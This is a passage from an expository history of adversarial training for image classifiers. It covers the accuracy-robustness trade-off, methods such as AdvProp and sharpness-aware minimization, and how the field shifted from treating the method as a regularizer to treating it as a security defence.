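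Critics accepted that clean accuracy falls in practice but doubted that the loss was unavoidable. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the distances between images of different classes in standard datasets and found them too large for the usual perturbations to bridge. In principle, a function that changes slowly enough around each image could therefore be both accurate and resistant to perturbations. On this account, accuracy falls because training methods either fail to make networks smooth enough or generalize badly. The argument does not show that such a function could be learned from a training set of 50,000 photographs.

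Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues gave a different account in 2020. They studied linear regression in a case where the best model has no error with or without perturbations, so accuracy and robustness need not trade off. Adding perturbed examples with perfectly correct targets could still increase the error on clean test data, because the extra examples can push the fit the wrong way in directions that limited data do not cover. Adding unlabelled data, with labels predicted by an ordinary model, removed this increase. This account and the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues differ on whether enough data would close the gap in clean accuracy. That remains unsettled for real photographs, where both effects may be at work.

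Some newer methods are based on the idea that adversarial training erases useful features. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) limits where perturbations can change an image, so that the network can still learn from the meaningful parts, and reports better clean accuracy with equal or better resistance to attack. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) attributes part of the drop in clean accuracy to features that are hard to learn under attack, and adjusts the training labels to make learning easier.

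### Separate statistics and perturbed weights

In 2019, Cihang Xie and colleagues did improve accuracy on clean ImageNet images with AdvProp, a method they introduced in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. They blamed the earlier lack of gains on batch normalization, which relies on the mean and spread of the signals in each batch. Adversarial images change both, so a network trained on mixed batches, like those of Kurakin and his co-authors, learns statistics that describe neither kind of image properly.

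AdvProp keeps separate normalization statistics for clean and adversarial images, while both kinds train the same convolutional filters. At test time the network uses only the clean set. AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, by 0.7 points, almost exactly the amount Inception v3 had lost. A still larger version reached 85.5%, which was then the best result without extra training data. Larger networks gained more, and the best attack strength increased with network size. This supports the advice from 2016 in one respect, since a larger network has more overfitting for a regularizer to correct. But the gains also suggest that part of the earlier loss came from how the network mixed the two kinds of image.

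Other researchers moved the perturbation from the inputs to the weights. In sharpness-aware minimization, which Pierre Foret and colleagues proposed in 2020, the program finds the small change $v$ to the parameters that most increases the loss, then trains the network to have a low loss there too:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert v\rVert_2 \le \rho} J(\theta + v, x, y), \qquad v \approx \rho\,\frac{\nabla_\theta J(\theta, x, y)}{\lVert \nabla_\theta J(\theta, x, y)\rVert_2}$$

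The method takes the same $L_2$ gradient step as Lyu and colleagues, but applies it to the parameters instead of the pixels. It favours parameters in a flat region, where small changes do little harm, and it lowered clean test error on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It may avoid the usual loss of clean accuracy because it leaves the inputs, and so all their useful features, intact. For the same reason, its success is only indirect evidence that perturbing inputs helps.

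*Adversarial weight perturbation*, also from 2020, changes both the weights and the inputs to make resistance to attacks carry over better to new data.

### Clean accuracy in 2025 and 2026

For networks that people train to resist attacks, the loss of clean accuracy is still large. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 models from RobustBench, a public ranking of attack-resistant image classifiers, with ordinary models. For 90 of them Bunzel found a published accuracy for an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture:

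| Dataset and perturbation limit | Matched models | Average change in clean accuracy | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, max norm 8/255 | 41 | −7.9 points | −2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ norm 0.5 | 9 | −4.0 points | −0.8 |
| CIFAR-100, max norm 8/255 | 10 | −14.0 points | −6.9 |
| ImageNet, max norm 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 points | +0.4 |

The matched comparisons are imperfect because the ordinary and resistant models often had different training recipes. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models in the max-norm group also used extra data, which should make their loss of accuracy look smaller. The newest model dates from 2024. More importantly, the designers chose perturbation sizes to suit the security benchmark. The table therefore shows how much accuracy the models lost in reaching a fixed level of resistance, but not whether some smaller perturbation would have improved clean accuracy.

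Experiments on MNIST can no longer settle that question. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, four convolutional networks, including one trained on PGD examples, each classified more than 99.4% of clean digits correctly, and their scores differed by at most ten digits. The paper calls the ordering inconclusive and notes that clean accuracy on MNIST may be too close to its maximum to show any loss.

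Gains still appear where training data are scarce, as when fine-tuning language models on small datasets, or where the test data differ from the training data. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025), Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues trained networks on recordings aimed at individual birds and tested them on general recordings of a habitat, with background noise and overlapping calls. Their method perturbed both the inputs and the weights. It also penalized differences between predictions on clean and perturbed inputs, much as VAT does.

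They scored the networks by mean average precision, which approaches 1 as a network more consistently ranks recordings that contain a given species above those that don't. On unaltered recordings, the average score across seven test datasets rose from 0.38 to 0.41 for a standard convolutional network and from 0.38 to 0.42 for one that compares sounds with learned examples. The baselines used the same data augmentation, so augmentation doesn't explain the gain. The method perturbed both inputs and weights, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

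The largest gain, from 0.25 to 0.32, came on a particularly noisy dataset. There was almost no gain on the dataset where ordinary training already scored 0.68. Heinrich and his co-authors estimated how much each test dataset differed from the training data, and found a rank correlation of 0.43 between that difference and the gain. A variant that perturbed the network's internal representation more directly had smaller gains but a correlation of 0.75. With only seven datasets, neither correlation is strong evidence that adversarial training helps more when the test data differ more from the training data.

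## Why generalization came before security

Most people who now train a network on adversarial examples want it to resist attacks, and they accept some loss of clean accuracy in return. The first groups to try the method cared more about clean test error, and one of them did not report resistance to attacks. Their papers make these priorities clear but seldom explain them, so any account of the reasons is partly inference. The best-supported explanation is that they saw adversarial examples as a sign that networks had learned their tasks badly, and hoped that correcting this would also reduce ordinary mistakes. They also had no particular attacker to defend against.

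### What the papers gave as their aims

Szegedy and colleagues set out to describe two surprising properties of neural networks, and adversarial examples were the second. Because the same examples fooled many different networks, the researchers suggested that "back-feeding adversarial examples to training might improve generalization of the resulting models". Their paper does not mention anyone who might want to fool a network. A defender would first want to know how easily the network trained on pools of adversarial examples could still be fooled, but the paper gives that network's clean test error and no measure of this.

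A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues ended their abstract with the maxout network's lower test error and did not mention there that the network had also become more resistant to adversarial examples. In the body of the paper, they reported the resistance after the test error and introduced it with the word "also". They still cared about resistance, calling the discovery of the flaw an opportunity to fix it and noting that no model had yet resisted adversarial examples while keeping the best accuracy on clean inputs.

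The plainest statement of priorities is in Goodfellow's *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a post for the data science site KDnuggets. Responding to the objection that adversarial examples don't matter because they don't occur in practice, Goodfellow first argued that training a model to resist them can improve its accuracy on ordinary examples. He then added that there may be a real adversary, such as a spammer trying to get past a filter. The order may not mean much, since the post's last sentence puts security first and a better understanding of the task second.

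The table sets out the aims of the main early papers.

| Work | Main aim | Treatment of the other aim |
|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | Describe unexpected properties of networks; suggest a way to improve generalization | No measure of resistance after adversarial training |
| Gu and Rigazio, 2014 | Resist adversarial examples | Accepted slightly more clean errors |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | Explain adversarial examples and reduce test error | Reported resistance second |
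| Nøkland, 2015 | Improve ordinary training | Also tested adversarial digits |
| Lyu and colleagues, 2015 | Build models robust to adversarial examples | Presented low clean error as the main result |
| Shaham and colleagues, 2015 | Explain why adversarial training helps | Also tested altered images |
| Huang and colleagues, 2015 | Resist perturbations | Put the analysis of regularization in an appendix |
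| Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016 | Regularize text classifiers | Did not propose a defence |

Work on improving generalization overlapped with work on resisting adversarial examples. Gu and Rigazio had already made resistance their goal when Goodfellow and colleagues cited them in 2014. In November 2015, the groups led by Shaham and Huang published the same min-max objective with different aims. Lyu and colleagues wrote in their introduction that one could build models immune to adversarial examples or use the examples to improve performance. The same mathematics suited both purposes, so the choice depended on what each group wanted to measure.

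### Security in the *Deep Learning* textbook

*Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016) was probably the most widely read introduction to adversarial training among students. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville put the method in the chapter *Regularization for Deep Learning*, between dropout and methods that make a network ignore known variations such as small shifts. They acknowledge that adversarial examples matter for computer security but call this "beyond the scope of this chapter". They include adversarial examples because training on them can reduce the error rate on the original test set.

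A chapter on regularization would naturally leave security aside, so that sentence is weak evidence of what its authors thought about attacks. Their decision to teach the method in this chapter is better evidence of their views, and it suggests they saw the method as a regularizer.

They had settled on this treatment by the summer of 2015. Two drafts from that year, *Regularization* and *Regularization of Deep or Distributed Models*, set security aside in the same words as the later version. The revisions expanded the case for adversarial training as a regularizer. The drafts credit only Szegedy and colleagues with the reduction in test error, while the later version also credits the maxout experiments and adds a paragraph on virtual adversarial training as a way to learn from unlabelled data.

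### A sign of poor learning

The textbook chapter also gives a reason for studying adversarial examples. Networks had begun to match people on some test sets, which raised the question of whether they understood the tasks as people do. Searching for inputs that a network gets wrong is one way to find out. Yoshua Bengio, one of the book's authors, later recalled in a news feature reposted by Portside that everyone knew these systems sometimes made stupid mistakes. "What was a surprise was the type of mistake," he said.

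Goodfellow and colleagues put the point more strongly in 2014, comparing classifiers to a Potemkin village, a row of false house fronts built to impress visitors. They argued that the classifiers worked well on naturally occurring data but had not learned the concepts that determine the label. On this view, adversarial training is extra training on what the network has learned incorrectly, and an ordinary test is a reasonable way to check whether it worked.

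This is the best documented of the explanations, because several texts from the period state it directly. But it doesn't quite imply that test error should fall. If a network's superficial understanding already works on natural data, replacing it with real understanding may not lower test error. Szegedy and colleagues had a similar difficulty. They suggested that adversarial examples are so improbable that they rarely or never appear in a test set, so correcting them might not improve test results. Training a network to reject rubbish images, for instance, had not significantly lowered its test error. Researchers hoped for an improvement, and the MNIST results then encouraged that hope.

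The same view could also lead researchers to seek resistance to adversarial perturbations. Gu and Rigazio wanted networks that kept "local generalization in the input space", meaning that they should give the same answer for an image and its close neighbours. Other people would call this robustness. The early literature's frequent use of "generalization" therefore makes researchers seem less concerned with resistance than they were.

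### The habits of benchmark research

Clean test error also had a practical advantage because everyone already used it. A group that reduced the error on permutation-invariant MNIST could compare its result with a decade of published work. Resistance to adversarial perturbations had no common measure, so a reader could not tell from the published figures which network was hardest to fool. Szegedy and colleagues measured the average size of the smallest perturbation that fooled a network, as did Gu and Rigazio. Goodfellow and colleagues fixed the perturbation size and counted mistakes, and Huang and colleagues designed their own attack.

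This probably affected which results people put in their abstracts. It can't explain the whole pattern, since three of the groups in the table made resistance their main goal despite the lack of a standard measure.

In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) wrote that researchers usually assumed examples were drawn independently from one distribution. Until about 2013, even this setting was difficult, and most researchers had no interest in adversarial examples because "mistakes were the rule, not the exception". Networks' failures on slightly altered images seemed strange only once they did well on ordinary test sets.

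An attacker can violate both parts of the assumption that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. The attacker can choose inputs unlike the training data, so the distributions differ, and can submit one misclassified input repeatedly, so the examples are not independent. If a classifier is right on 99% of test images, it fails about once in a hundred uses when images are drawn independently from the test distribution. But someone who has found one failing image can make it fail every time, and the test error does not measure that risk.

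Goodfellow recalled this after moving into security research, so hindsight may have sharpened his account, but the early texts support it. In the textbook drafts, the benefit of adversarial training is explicitly measured on a test set of independent, identically distributed examples. The argument that adversarial examples are too rare to appear in tests is also reassuring only if test examples are drawn that way.

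Some readers rejected the argument at once. In *Does Deep Learning Have Deep Flaws?* (June 2014), Bi replied that rare does not mean never, and asked readers to imagine such blind spots in criminal detection, security devices or banking systems. Bi was a master's student in data science writing for a general audience. If Bi could see the security problem within six months of the first paper, specialists could see it too, and the usual assumptions probably just made them think it was someone else's subject.

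### No attacker to defend against

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as minimizing the worst-case error "when the data is perturbed by an adversary", and as learning to play a game. But this adversary was a step in the training program. They did not specify what a real attacker would want, know about the network, or be able to change.

In the 2018 retrospective, Goodfellow argued that studying security requires settling these questions, including who moves first. If the attacker moves first, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins, which is not much more interesting than ordinary data augmentation. If the defender moves first, the attacker can study the finished system and adapt, which makes defense extremely difficult. The early experiments on clean test error used digits written by people who were not trying to fool a classifier, so they did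 not need to specify who moved first.

Goodfellow also described a calculation that helps explain why the order of priorities was reasonable. Suppose a defence loses $a$ percentage points of accuracy on clean inputs and gains $b$ points on attacked ones, and that a share $q$ of all inputs are attacks. If every mistake is equally costly and $q$ is the same for both models, the defence reduces the total number of mistakes when

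$$q\,b > (1-q)\,a, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

Goodfellow estimated that one defence on ImageNet was worth using only if at least about 7.1% of inputs were attacks. This was the threshold even though, by this formula, the defence gained about 13 points of accuracy under attack for every point it lost on clean images.

A spam filter easily passes that threshold, but an image classifier in 2014 almost certainly did not, so a method that only improved resistance would have had little practical use. If adversarial training also reduces clean error, however, $a$ is negative and the method is worth using even when $q$ is zero. Early researchers did not make this calculation, but it shows why a small gain on clean digits could seem more valuable than a large gain on altered ones.

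Doubts about the danger would also have led authors to put generalization before security. In a KDnuggets post, Goodfellow treats the belief that adversarial examples don't matter in practice as a widespread misconception. Lyu and colleagues listed as an open question why such perturbations are uncommon in real applications. A lower test error could persuade readers who doubted that attackers existed, which may be why Goodfellow offered it first. He did not share their doubt, and explained in the same post that adversarial examples carry over between models, so an attacker does not need access to the target model.

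The post grew out of a debate on the site about whether deep learning was fundamentally flawed. Lipton had earlier pointed out, in *(Deep Learning's Deep Flaws)'s Deep Flaws*, that many of the problems occur throughout machine learning, and suggested that the whole field might benefit from algorithms robust to adversarial examples. His argument for robustness also did not depend on an attacker.

### Security researchers were there first

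Generalization came before security only in deep learning. *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (Goodfellow, 2016) gives a timeline that starts with work by Dalvi and colleagues in 2004 on fooling spam filters. It then lists work by Battista Biggio and colleagues on evading classifiers, including neural networks, before the paper by Szegedy and colleagues. Biggio's group published earlier in 2013, although Goodfellow later described the two projects as concurrent and recalled an email from Bengio about Szegedy's work in 2012.

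The two communities had some contact. Lyu and colleagues cited data-mining research on models that withstand attacks, including a study linking such attacks to regularizers for certain loss functions. Still, the deep learning papers mostly started from the blind spots Szegedy had reported and took their benchmarks from image recognition.

Gu and Rigazio came closest to a security study in 2014. They imagined one attacker who knew a network's parameters and could make it fail consistently, and another who knew less but built adversarial examples on a separate model. They trained an autoencoder to remove adversarial perturbations before the image reached the classifier, and it corrected at least 90% of the resulting errors. They then tested this defence as the first attacker would, by treating the autoencoder and classifier as one network and searching for new adversarial examples. Fooling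 the combined network took smaller perturbations than fooling the original.

Researchers studying regularization would have had no reason to run the second test, and the autoencoder would have looked like a success to them if it had left clean accuracy unchanged. The finding led Gu and Rigazio to train the whole network for resistance with their contractive penalty, accepting the small increase in clean error.

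By November 2015, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues had begun to specify the attacker missing from earlier work. In an abstract that Durusau (2015) quoted on a blog about data and semantics, they proposed to "formalize the space of adversaries" against deep networks. Their title included the phrase "in adversarial settings", and Durusau asked what other type of setting there would be.

### The change of purpose in 2016 and 2017

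In October 2016 Goodfellow, who had by then moved to OpenAI, gave Berkeley students the lecture containing the timeline. It covered how adversarial examples can compromise machine-learning systems, how to defend against them, and how to use them to improve learning "even when there is no adversary". In 2014 the lower test error had needed no such qualification. The words "even when" suggest that by 2016 an audience would expect an adversary, and that regularization had become an additional use.

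The practical attacks listed in the lecture involved an attacker with a goal and a realistic amount of access, which the first papers had lacked. Researchers had fooled classifiers that other companies hosted and that they could reach only over the internet, networks that detect malicious software, and systems that received altered images through a camera.

Goodfellow also listed twelve defences that had failed, including the regularizers weight decay, dropout, training with noise and double backpropagation. Evidently a method could reduce overfitting without giving much protection, so researchers could no longer assume that better generalization would provide security. Adversarial training had worked best against adversarial examples, but Goodfellow warned that weaknesses persisted. On the concluding slide, he wrote that attacking was easy and defending difficult, and that adversarial training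 provided regularization and semi-supervised learning.

The case for adversarial training as a regularizer was weakening at the same time. It had improved clean accuracy on MNIST, but it slightly reduced it in the ImageNet experiments of November 2016. In 2017, training against many-step attacks made models more resistant but reduced clean accuracy further. Once adversarial training lowered accuracy, most users had a reason to adopt it only if they expected attacks. The new attacks and the loss of the accuracy gain therefore both favoured security as the reason for using it, and it is unclear from the record which mattered more.

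Goodfellow's publications changed too. ML Anthology lists five ICLR 2017 papers with Goodfellow as an author. Three are about attacks or resistance to them, one is about protecting private training data, and the fifth is the text classification paper, which used adversarial training purely as a regularizer.

By then, others were reading the older work as research on attacks. In February 2017, the introductory blog post *When DNNs go wrong* put "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" on a reading list with papers about fooling networks. All but the first entry on the list came from an OpenAI post, "Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples". Goodfellow co-wrote that post, which defined adversarial examples as inputs that "an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". He had coined the term while helping to write the 2013 paper, and in 2018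 he noted that its meaning had changed. The original examples were slightly altered images, while the new definition required an attacker but not a small alteration.

The older purpose remained part of teaching. In May 2017, Goodfellow still promised to cover both uses in a Stanford lecture, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (2017). That September, in the talk *Adversarial Machine Learning for Security and Privacy* (2017), he contrasted traditional machine learning, which looks for the minimum of a function, with adversarial machine learning, which looks for the equilibrium of a game. The talk was for a workshop on adversarial machine learning, so its title partly reflects its audience.

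By 2018, Goodfellow described the regularizing effect as happening "in some cases", while the strongest defences tended to reduce clean accuracy. Goodfellow also criticized how the field had come to study security. Most papers measured resistance to small, norm-limited changes to test images, the kind used in the first experiments. Goodfellow called this a toy game, useful for basic research because it was clear and difficult, but irrelevant to most practical security problems.
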